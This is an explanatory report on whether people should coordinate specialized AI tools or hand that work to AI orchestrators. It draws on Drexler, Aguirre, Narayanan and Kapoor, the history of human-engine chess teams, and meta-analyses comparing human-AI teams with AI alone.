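# Humans as the integration layer over specialized AI tools

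## What it means for people to coordinate specialized AI tools

One way to use advanced AI at work is to keep each AI system specialized and have people combine the results. A firm uses one system for searching, another for calculations and another for writing, while an employee divides up the job, passes results between systems, resolves contradictions and decides what happens to the finished product. The alternative is to give the whole job to an AI system that also does the coordinating. Writers on AI have discussed versions of the human-run approach since at least 2019, mostly because it seems to keep people in control of what AI does, and partly because it seems to keep them employed.

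A *specialized AI tool* is an AI system that does one bounded kind of task and has no authority over the whole job. The system can have broad knowledge even though its task is limited. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) uses machine translation as an example. A translation system may improve with deep knowledge of history, chemistry or psychology, but it still only translates text. A specialized tool can therefore be a large general model restricted by instructions and permissions.

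*Integration work* is the work of turning the output of several tools into one finished job. A person who does this for several AI tools is a *human coordinator*, and an AI system that does it instead is an *AI orchestrator*.

### The five parts of integration work

Suppose a bicycle maker asks a consultancy whether it should start selling electric cargo bikes in Poland. The consultancy assigns the market report to one analyst, who has five AI tools. A search tool finds sales figures, regulations and competitors' prices. A cleaning tool puts the figures into one table with consistent units and dates. An analysis tool estimates the market's size and growth rate, a chart tool draws the graphs, and a drafting tool writes the text. The tools are not connected to one another, so the analyst has to move everything between them.

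The analyst starts by **dividing** the job. A search tool can't look up whether to enter a market, so the analyst breaks that into questions closer to what it can look up: how many cargo bikes Poles buy, what they pay, who sells them, and what the safety rules require. Later steps won't repair a poor division, because if nobody asks about second-hand sales, no search will cover them.

**Routing** means choosing which tool gets which piece of the work, and in what order. This is close to trivial with five tools and a familiar kind of report. It gets harder when the job changes partway through, for example when the analysis shows that delivery companies buy most of the bikes and the coordinator has to start a new search for fleet contracts.

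**Carrying context** means giving each tool the information it needs from earlier steps and from outside the job. The client mentioned on the phone that it will not build a new factory, and the cleaning tool converted złoty to euros at last year's rate. The drafting tool has neither fact unless the analyst passes it on. *More AI agents can mean more work for humans* (Arick Goomanovsky, 2026) describes the same chore among software developers who run several coding agents at once (an agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal without instructions at each step). One agent plans, another writes code and a third reviews it, while the developer spends a surprising amount of time copying information between them. Goomanovsky, who runs the company BAND and writes as a vendor, calls this person a "router". The person who carries information between systems also controls what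 information each one receives, so a firm that removes the person from the handoff loses that check.

**Reconciling** starts when results disagree. The search tool returns two figures for last year's sales, one nearly double the other, because a trade association counted leased bikes and the statistics office did not. The chart and the draft use different figures. The analyst has to notice the mismatch, find out why it happened, pick a definition and correct everything that depends on it.

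Finally, the person **decides** what to do with the results: whether the report is good enough to send, whether the evidence is too weak to support a recommendation, and whether to tell the client to stay out of Poland.

These activities overlap in the analyst's day, but a firm can automate them separately. Goomanovsky would automate "clerical coordination" and leave judgment to people. He argues that a person should approve risky actions and resolve ambiguous situations, but should not spend the day carrying context between agents. In the market report, software would take over the routing and most of the carrying, while the analyst would still make the decisions and do the harder reconciling.

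### Integrating, approving and setting the goal

*Human in the loop* is the usual name for any arrangement in which a system cannot act or continue without a person's input. The phrase covers jobs that give people very different amounts of knowledge and influence.

The analyst with five tools is an integrator. By the time the report is ready, the analyst has seen the raw figures, knows about the leased bikes, and has had a dozen chances to change direction.

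If an AI orchestrator does the dividing, routing, carrying and reconciling, and the workflow includes a *human checkpoint*, a point where work stops until a person has reviewed or approved it, the analyst becomes an approver of finished reports. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes how limited this role can be in medicine. When the AI system CheXpert and a radiologist read a case differently, the radiologist could only choose between the software's statistical best guess and her own judgment. A tool designed for collaboration might have led to a third diagnosis that neither had reached. Approvers also face *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgment or other evidence should have led them to reject it.

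A goal-setter is even less involved in the work. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, describes an arrangement in which a person sets an end goal and some constraints, and the AI system finds and uses the means. Its example is a driverless taxi. A passenger who had to specify every action would never arrive, and the car has no time to consult anyone in the split second before a collision. The paper acknowledges that this arrangement reduces human control and oversight. For the market report, a goal-setter enters the client's question and a budget, then waits for the result.

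The same person may do all of these jobs in one afternoon, integrating on one project and clicking "approve" on another. But a company that promises to keep humans in the loop has not said which job it means, and evidence about one may not apply to the others. For example, how well a radiologist overrules software is weak evidence of how well an analyst who handled the data from the start will perform.

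### Where the proposals come from

The best-known proposals all come near the analyst with five tools, and none of them quite matches it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler proposes *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS), a growing collection of systems that each provide a service such as translation, engineering design or testing. Together, they would eventually cover everything a general AI could do, including developing new services. Drexler offers CAIS as an alternative to the assumption that highly advanced AI must be a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. He thinks such a collection would be easier to control, since engineers can test its components separately, limit the information each one receives, and have independent systems criticize one another's proposals.

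Drexler describes automating the coordination of specialized AI tools, rather than leaving it to people. He writes that complex services can come from combinations of more specialized providers, "some of which provide the service of aggregating and coordinating other service providers". A complete set of services would include a seamless interface to all the rest. In biomedical research, he expects AI to be capable of both managerial and technical tasks.

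He even sketches how routing could work without a person. Represent each task and each service as a vector, a list of tens to thousands of numbers, so that a task lies close to the services that suit it. A common measure of closeness between a task *q* and a service *k* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*q*, *k*) = (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|)

In a space with many dimensions, two vectors pointing in random directions almost always score near 0. A score well above 0 therefore indicates a real match, and the system sends the task to the nearest service. This was already practical at scale. Drexler cites an algorithm, which Alibaba was using to recommend products, that finds 100 near neighbors among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor.

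Drexler distinguishes three roles for people. *Participation* means acting inside a process and possibly delaying it, *guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results, and *monitoring* means watching in order to intervene if something looks unsafe. He argues that in basic AI research, people can guide and monitor from outside the main loop without slowing it, and their participation is optional. He does not extend this argument to applications that act directly on the world, and he expects many of them to need extensive human involvement. In engineering design, he counts human oversight as a source of value because finding out what people want is part of the design task.

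Drexler also expects people to keep making strategic decisions. He argues that competition will push missile guidance and financial trading toward AI control because speed decides the outcome there. In strategy, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make an excellent decision can equally offer a person a set of excellent options. He adds that senior decision makers will probably want to keep their authority. Of the five parts of integration work, Drexler gives a reason for people to keep deciding, but not for them to keep routing tasks or carrying context.

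*Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025) is more restrictive. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. He calls for a halt to AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants "tool AI" instead, which the chapter *Engineering the future* describes as AI that people control and use, rather than AI that rivals or replaces them. He worries least about systems with only one of the three properties. For example, an auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable, but only at Go. He considers systems with two of the properties more useful but riskier, and thinks they would take major efforts to manage.

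The closest Aguirre comes to the analyst's setup is the composite system, in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can monitor and understand. No component would come close to general intelligence, but the whole system would be general and capable. He calls for "meaningful human control" over such systems, which has two conditions. First, people should be deeply involved in what the system does and should not delegate the key decisions to it. Second, where the system acts autonomously, its makers should guarantee limits on what it can do. A guarantee here means a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. The reason might be a formal proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. These conditions don't require a person to carry each result by hand from one component to the next. An AI orchestrator with proven limits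 might meet them, provided people still made the key decisions.

He still held this position in May 2026, when he argued for purpose-built tools under human control in the podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. The Future of Life Institute lists legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation among the measures he wants to support such tools.

Unlike Aguirre, who makes a proposal, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mostly predict how work will change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. They think a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI as it takes over more physical and mental tasks. Their precedent is the factory, where people once did most of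 the work by hand and now monitor automated lines, program robots, check quality and coordinate the response when equipment fails.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "control" broadly. It includes auditing a system before and during its use, monitoring it and stepping in when it behaves unexpectedly, and building circuit breakers that halt it past a safety threshold. It can also include specification, or saying exactly what one wants, which takes a surprising share of the effort when a company outsources software development. They place this human work "at the boundary between AI systems performing different tasks", which is close to the analyst's role.

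They do not, however, want a person to approve everything. They define human-in-the-loop control more strictly than most, as review and approval of every AI decision or action, and expect that in most settings it will either decay into rubber-stamping or lose out to a less safe competitor. They acknowledge that firms will face "an ever-present temptation" to remove people from the boundaries between tasks and let AI do larger tasks from end to end. But they argue that this makes systems harder to understand and control, that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can strengthen the incentive to keep people in charge. Their forecast depends on their view that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people using AI, and it excludes military uses. In a slide deck of the same title, Narayanan says of labor that "everything will change yet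 mostly stay the same."

### Two claims and an objection

Supporters make two separate claims for human coordination, often together. The first is that it allows oversight, because a person who passes results from one tool to the next sees the intermediate work, can catch an error before it spreads, and can stop the process. No AI system has authority over the whole job. The second is that it provides employment, because someone has to do the integration work, and that work grows as a firm uses more tools.

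In the "Augmented Growth" scenario of *AI Scenarios 2030*, a UK government planning document, AI keeps improving, people stay in the loop for most tasks, many new roles appear and the economy booms. This is one of several scenarios, and it assumes that human oversight and job growth go together. People can also keep oversight of AI while many jobs disappear. Aguirre argues for oversight but still thinks "huge labor displacement" is probable over a period of years even if the world sticks to tools, so he recommends some form of universal basic income or assets.

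The objection is that tools get faster and cheaper every year while the analyst does not. The analyst's coordination may soon become a *bottleneck task*, which limits total output however much the other tasks improve. Goomanovsky describes an early stage of this, in which each increase in machine output lengthens the queue of handoffs, checks and decisions waiting for a person. A consultancy that replaced the analyst with an orchestrator could deliver the cargo-bike report sooner and charge less, and its rivals would have to follow or lose clients. On this view, competition eliminates both the analyst's job and the human oversight that came with it. Some critics go further and argue that people tend to turn useful tools into agents, whatever the designers intended.

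### One general model under several restrictions

In 2019, Drexler wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default". By late 2026, generality has become the default. One general model can search the web, write code to clean a table, fit a trend, draw a chart and write the text. It can also plan these steps and carry them out, working unsupervised for longer and longer stretches.

Many specialized tools are now general models with restrictions. The analyst's five tools might be five copies of one model. The search copy can access the web but cannot open the client's files. The cleaning copy can run code in a single folder, and the drafting copy receives only the tables that the analyst has checked. Security engineers call this *least privilege*, the principle that each user or program gets only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it for AI. These limits are worth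 keeping because a restricted copy is easier to test and can do less harm when it fails. But they are settings that an administrator can change. The consultancy could create an AI orchestrator by giving a sixth copy authority over the other five.

Developers are already building orchestrators. The company Noeri, in a passage Jack Clark quotes in his newsletter Import AI, reports that a small model directing a team of other models and tools can outperform frontier models, the most capable general models of the day. But orchestrated agents can get stuck. Goomanovsky describes two coding agents that could recognize that their conversation had become circular but kept it going, each trying to persuade the other to stop. Fixed workflows prevent such loops when the steps are predictable, but many valuable jobs change partway through. Orchestration is also harder in large companies, which run agents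 from several vendors under different owners and permissions. These problems are minor for a routine market report from a single consultancy. If an analyst still coordinates the five tools, it is because the firm, its client or a regulator wants a person in that role.

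## Human and engine teams in chess from 1998 to today

Chess has the longest record of people coordinating specialized AI tools that outplay them. These tools are chess engines, programs that search ahead from a position and score the possible moves. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. A year later Kasparov introduced *advanced chess*, in which each player can consult an engine but still decides every move. Players came to call a team of a human and an engine a *centaur*.

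Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played the first advanced chess match in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each had an hour per game, and they tied 3–3. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, the engine was meant to calculate and check tactics while the person suggested moves and planned further ahead.

### The freestyle tournaments

Freestyle chess removed the remaining limits, so an entrant could be any number of people using any computers and engines. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored the eight largest events, known as PAL/CSS, which ran online from 2005 to 2008.

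Two amateurs from New Hampshire won the first. Steven Cramton had a US rating of 1685 and Zackary Stephen one of 1398, which are ordinary club players' ratings. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that they used three computers and four engines (Fritz, Shredder, Junior and Chess Tiger). In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own, by 2½ to 1½. Some of the grandmasters in the event had ratings about 1,000 points higher than theirs. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

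1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

so without computers, a player 1,000 points below a grandmaster should score about one point in 300 games.

Kasparov concluded from this result that weak players with a good way of working with their machines can beat strong players with a worse one. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), a paper on military simulation, reports his related remark that the future of chess might depend on which humans play with which machines, and through which interfaces.

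One tournament is weak evidence for that. The final lasted four games and was decided by one point. Nobody entered the same three computers without Cramton and Stephen, so nobody knows how much the two men added. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* points out that showing *synergy*, where a team does better than either the person or the AI alone, requires measuring the team, the person and the AI separately. Later winners also had advantages other than good process. An entrant using Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, won the second event. Two more went to Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, the engine that soon dominated the others.

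### What the human did

The human's job was much like the integration work of the analyst with five tools. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, lists the ways a person could usefully influence the analysis: deciding how much time to give a position, choosing which variations to examine further, comparing several engines, picking among moves that the engines score equally, and using knowledge of typical structures. Centaurs did much of the work before the game, preparing openings that led to positions they wanted. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, directed and promoted freestyle tournaments, so he was not a neutral observer, but he is frank about the centaurs' weaknesses.

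*USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) gives the clearest example of a person directing an engine's search. In 2017, Jon Edwards played a correspondence game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian champion. On move 12, Edwards played a bishop move that engines rejected because it seemed to lose a knight. They had stopped searching the line too early, and the engine found that White was winning only after Edwards entered the next few moves by hand, up to a bishop sacrifice on move 16. He knew where to look because he had written a book about that type of sacrifice.

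People also failed at this job. A second engine that evaluates a position differently helps only if the coordinator consults it in time. In a 2014 game that Nickel describes, Erdogan Günes traded into an even endgame and missed a winning queen check because he trusted several engines that scored the check as a draw. His opponent, William Fuller, saw the winning idea on his own screen, where the engine Komodo had found it during the three and a half minutes Günes took to move.

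### Regan's comparison with engines playing alone

*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) gives the usual account of the freestyle years, that centaurs outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. The largest statistical comparison only partly supports that account. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, rated the quality of moves instead of counting wins. He compared 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events, each covering at least 100 moves, with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Half of the engine performances came from computer championships and half from long matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines.

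Regan had a newer engine, Stockfish 4, analyze every game, and he computed three measures. *Move matching* is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice. *Average error* is the value lost per move, in units of a pawn:

average error = (1/*N*) × Σ (value of the best move − value of the move played)

The third measure scales down errors in lopsided positions, because players lose more value per move once one side is ahead.

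The two groups were the same size, so equally good play would put about 50 freestyle performances in the top 100. Freestyle took 85 of the top 100 places and 8 of the top 10 on move matching, but it "does not quite break even" on either error measure.

The error measures matter more here than move matching. If three moves are equally good, average error is zero for any of them, but move matching gives credit only for the one Stockfish lists first. A team that consults several engines and plays the move most of them rank first will probably match another engine often, whether or not the team's moves are better. Regan had already found one bias of this kind in his 2010 version of the study, which used Rybka 3 to evaluate moves when many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka. He switched to Stockfish partly for that reason, and the lead in move matching remained.

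Most of the engine performances that beat the centaurs on error came from CEGT's matches, which gave each side two hours for the first 40 moves. Freestyle players had less time, with 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus 15 to 30 seconds per move. With equal time, the centaurs might have led on error too. Nickel, looking back at the same events, says the results favored centaurs, especially when they could prepare for a known opponent, though engines held them to many draws. This evidence suggests that centaurs in those years were about as good as the best engines and sometimes better, though Regan's figures don't show a large advantage.

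*Modeling the Centaur* also reports an experiment that paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, with Leela, an engine trained by playing itself. A third component chose whose move to play. The pair had high potential for synergy. A neural network that learned to choose by trial and error, with no chess expertise, chose better than the expert it was compared with, so the coordinator need not be a person even when the two kinds of player complement each other.

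### The 2014 Freestyle Battle

The Freestyle Battle, held online from February to April 2014, was a more direct test because centaurs and unaided engines played in the same event. Thirty entrants each played 29 games, choosing before every round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against engines, drawn 59 and lost 13.

That is a score of 55.7%, or a lead of about 40 rating points by the Elo formula. Some of the lead came from having White, who moves first, more often. Centaurs had White in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came with it. If each side had played White equally often, the centaurs' score would have been about 54%. The standard error over 96 games is about three percentage points, so the remaining lead could easily be luck. The results also depended heavily on which engine the centaurs faced. A private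 engine called Cryptic, running on unusually powerful hardware, played 30 of these games, winning four, losing four and drawing 22.

Nickel attributes the centaurs' wins mainly to openings, and thinks their advantage almost vanished when they gained nothing from the opening. He also lists the disadvantages of having a human on the team. People took time to operate the engines, misread results and entered wrong moves, while an engine playing alone kept analyzing without interruption during its opponent's turn. Teams of several helpers could share the analysis, but coordinating them also took time. A centaur still won the event. Anson Williams of England and his helpers scored 20½ points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Three years later, an engine won a similar tournament, the Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third.

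### Correspondence chess and the rise of the draw

Correspondence players have days for each move, so they avoid the time pressure that hurt centaurs in freestyle. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits engines, and its world championship is now the main place where people and engines compete together at the highest level. CCLA, the American correspondence league, has counted the results of the first 32 finals. Gian-Maria Tani, the ICCF official in charge of title tournaments, reports on the later ones.

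| Final | Years | Games finished | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 52 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54.4% |
| 21st | 2005–2008 | 105 | 72 | 68.6% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 136 | 112 | 82.4% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
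| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |
| 34th | 2024– | about 57 of 105 | all | 100% so far |

The small fall after the 30th final is misleading. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of his 16 games. The other 16 finalists drew 116 of the 120 games they played among themselves. Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws, finishing ahead of three others with the same score on a tiebreak of 68.25 to 68.

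No game in the 33rd correspondence chess world championship final was won through play. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, died during the tournament. The ten players credited with those wins drew all their other games and shared the title. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Česko má mistra světa v korespondenčním šachu*, the death went unnoticed for about six months. The 34th final started with 15 players because the ICCF could not find 17 who were qualified and willing. Tani (2026), in his next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, notes with regret that 54% of the 34th final's games had finished by August 2026, all as draws.

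Edwards gave two accounts of his title in 2023, and the one in the magazine story is hopeful. He owned two servers that together examined nearly 100 million positions a second, but he thought letting them choose the moves would be a mistake. Against Sergey Osipov, his engines gave more than a dozen moves the same score, turn after turn, even when he ran them for five days. He made his own long-term plan and used the engines to test it.

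His paper *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) is much gloomier. He writes that one of his two wins came from a clerical error. He could once win by out-researching opponents, but "everything has changed" since engines based on neural networks arrived. The main hope left for people may be slow maneuvering of the kind he tried against Osipov in a 119-move draw. He expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to feel the same pressure within a decade.

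### How far the analogy goes

The draws may mean that people no longer add anything to the engines, or that chess has almost nothing left for anyone to add. Good play by both sides seems to lead to a draw, and once every finalist can reach one, better judgment rarely affects the score.

The correspondence finals can't separate these explanations because every finalist is a person with engines. Edwards rejects the idea that anyone running Stockfish on a laptop could draw with the top players, and challenges those who believe it to prove it. The freestyle results are some independent evidence that the human edge was small by 2014, but they don't cover slow games, where people should do best. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes a trial of a scoring system that distinguishes between draws. A forum discussion, *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), mentions a high-level correspondence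 event with preset openings, which engine tournaments use to avoid endless draws. Unbalanced openings could show whether some centaurs are better than others, but the organizers would also have to let engines enter alone to find out whether the people matter.

Real work differs from chess in several ways, and they don't all favor the human coordinator. A chess engine needs no information beyond the position and the rules, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. The analyst writing the cargo-bike report knows from a phone call that the client won't build a factory. Such knowledge gives people an advantage over an AI orchestrator, but that advantage disappears if the firm records its calls and gives the orchestrator the transcripts.

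Most work also has no equivalent of the draw. A market report can nearly always be better, so a small human contribution would still be worth something. But the lack of a draw can also hurt people. A correspondence player who adds nothing to a strong engine can still draw with the champion, while a firm whose coordinator adds nothing can keep falling further behind a rival whose AI improves every year.

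Feedback is slower and less reliable outside chess. Engines improved by playing millions of games with a definite result, but a consultancy may not learn for years whether its advice about Poland was right. That makes the judgment harder to automate and also makes it harder for the analyst to learn when to overrule the tools, as Edwards did from decades of finished games.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* reports evidence that as engines improved, skill at playing chess predicted centaur results less well, while skill at selecting, configuring and tuning engines became important. Chess engines could not do this work themselves because they could only evaluate positions. A general model can select and configure other tools, which weakens the case for keeping people in that role.

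The time people spend is also a drawback, and tournament scores don't account for it. Edwards advises anyone who wants to compete at his level to retire first, since the chess leaves no room for a job and pays almost nothing. Even so, entries to the preliminary stage of the world championship rose by almost 23% in 2026, and a separate division without engines did not win majority support when the ICCF's rules committee discussed it, according to the ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*. Correspondence players keep coordinating the engines because they enjoy it and because the title goes to a person, but an employer paying an analyst by the hour needs another reason to keep a person in that role.

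## Whether people and AI together outperform AI alone

An employer might keep a human coordinator to get better work. Whether a person and AI working as a team do better depends on what they are compared with, and most published experiments use a comparison that favors the team.

### Augmentation and synergy

*Augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than the same person without it. Synergy, which the chess tournaments could not settle, means that the team also beats the AI working alone. If *H* is the person's score alone, *A* the AI's score alone and *T* the team's score, then

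augmentation: *T* > *H*

synergy: *T* > max(*H*, *A*)

Suppose the analyst's market reports average 60 points from clients when the analyst works without AI and 75 when the analyst coordinates the five tools. Reports from an AI orchestrator running the same tools average 80. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the tools raise the analyst's score by 15 points, but the consultancy would gain another five by replacing the analyst with the orchestrator.

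Synergy is the firm's only performance reason to keep the person, and it may not be enough. If the analyst's team scored 82, the extra two points would have to be worth more than the analyst's pay and the extra time the report takes.

Augmentation, meaning that people with AI outperform people alone, is the right test when something other than performance keeps the AI from doing the job alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) mentions legal, ethical and safety barriers to full automation. A hospital whose doctors must sign every diagnosis mostly wants to know which tools help doctors. But the doctors' jobs there depend on the signature rule and would be at risk if it changed.

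### Results across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone at MIT pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person, the AI and the team separately. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, which are measured differences between a team and what the researchers compared it with.

The experiments scored different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted each difference to a common unit called *Hedges' g*:

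*g* = (team's mean − comparison's mean) / standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4*d* − 1))

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If report scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a five-point improvement is a *g* of about 0.5. The last factor corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. With two separate groups, *d* is the total number of participants minus two, so for two groups of 20 the correction is only 2%. A positive *g* means the team did better, because the researchers reverse the sign for measures such as error rates, where lower is better.

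On average, teams of people and AI performed substantially better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An employer who cared only about measured performance should therefore have used the better of the two alone.

That average combines two opposite results. The team beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). This weakens the case that human coordination will survive on performance alone, since every task on which AI overtakes people moves from the first group to the second. Tasks that move later may behave differently, but the experiments give no reason to assume that they will.

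Most of those systems were simple classifiers by today's standards. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update that covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents do nearly all the work under a preregistered protocol. The agents began with 1,759 records from databases and earlier reviews, then followed citations forward and backward from each paper they accepted, which produced 15,495 records. They kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the papers, from which they extracted 1,955 effect sizes. The agents will repeat the process as new studies appear.

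The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had a model from a different company recheck samples of the decisions. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. The researchers warn that models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

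Teams again beat people working alone, with a *g* of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 70% of unaided people. The estimated gain may be somewhat high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. Across their 171 comparisons, the teams did worse on average than the better of the people or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrinks the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

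The confidence intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, and the two analyses share almost no studies, so the change doesn't show that teams are getting worse. Both analyses show augmentation without synergy. Results within each analysis also vary enormously, and most of that variation reflects real differences between the experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular firm. Because the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the AI systems in it are older than the ones firms now use.

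### How a person can make a good AI worse

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. That person had to judge, case by case, whether to trust the AI's opinion or their own. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at this judgment, which could explain why people who are free to accept the AI's answer can still do worse than the AI.

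One experiment used the same interface, similar participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. At identifying birds in pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%.

The hotel figures show how much the team had to gain. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, they would both be right 0.55 × 0.73 = 40% of the time and disagree 48% of the time. A review is either fake or genuine, so in a disagreement one of them must be right. Someone who always picked the right side would score 88%. Someone who always sided with the AI would be right in 69% of disagreements and score 73% overall. To score 69% overall, the participants must have been right in only about 60% of disagreements. They had useful information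 that the AI lacked, but overruled it too often to benefit.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied the information professional radiologists saw when they assessed a case. Seeing the AI's prediction did not improve their performance on average, but seeing contextual information that the AI lacked did.

The researchers traced the missing gain to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. The second error is easy to make when the radiologist and the AI examine the same image. Suppose a radiologist considers a disease as likely as not, then sees a faint shadow that raises the odds to 3 to 1. The AI also gives odds of 3 to 1. If the two were independent evidence, the radiologist should multiply the odds to get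 9 to 1, or a 90% probability. But if the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds no information, and the probability is still 75%.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is best to assign most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

The finding about context is more encouraging for the human coordinator. Having information the tools lacked helped the radiologists more than seeing the tools' output.

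### Dividing the work instead of sharing a decision

The radiologist and the AI were both answering the same question, but a human coordinator and a tool mostly answer different ones. The analyst decides what to estimate about the Polish market and the analysis tool estimates it, so the analyst has no separate estimate to compare with the tool's.

The 2026 update has some evidence that people and AI work better together when they handle different subtasks. Under that arrangement, their combined results compared more favorably with those of people alone (*p* = 0.005) and with those of the better of the two working alone (*p* = 0.031). This is the finding most favorable to human coordination in the two meta-analyses, but it is fragile.

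The researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. With ten independent tests and no real effects, there is a 27% chance that at least one would produce a *p*-value of 0.031 or lower. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as the kind of task or participant, so the researchers call the analysis exploratory. The *p*-value is also for the difference between experiments that divided the work and those that did not, so teams that divided the work could have done better than other teams and still done worse than the AI alone.

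Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average *g* was 0.22 in favor of synergy, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a large benefit or a moderate loss. Because the subtasks were already assigned, the participants didn't decide how to divide the work, as a coordinator would.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. On tasks the AI could do well, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a task just beyond the AI's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants without it. A coordinator who gives work to the wrong tool can therefore do worse than someone with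 no tools, and the range of tasks AI can do well changes with every new model.

A firm can also divide work by case, giving each one to either the AI or a person. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with online fact-checking. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and passed the uncertain claims to people, along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from choosing who should handle which claims. Showing people the prediction added a negligible amount, partly because they trusted their own information too much and partly because they put in less effort when the AI seemed confident.

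A made-up example shows how this produces synergy. An AI is confident about 80% of claims and gets 95% of those right. On the other 20%, it is right 60% of the time, while people are right 75% of the time. Alone, the AI scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. If people take the uncertain claims, the total rises to 91%. The gain depends on people being more accurate than the AI on those claims. If next year's model gets 80% of them right, passing them to people will lower overall accuracy.

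Under this policy, people also stop doing integration work. Software sorts the claims and sends some to employees, as a human coordinator would send work to tools.

### Doctors, AI and an AI orchestrator

Medicine has some of the clearest comparisons because researchers can give doctors and AI the same cases and check the answers. Margondai and colleagues report a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 doctors, 26 fully qualified and 24 in residency, and each had an hour for up to six written cases. Those with GPT-4 could use it however they liked.

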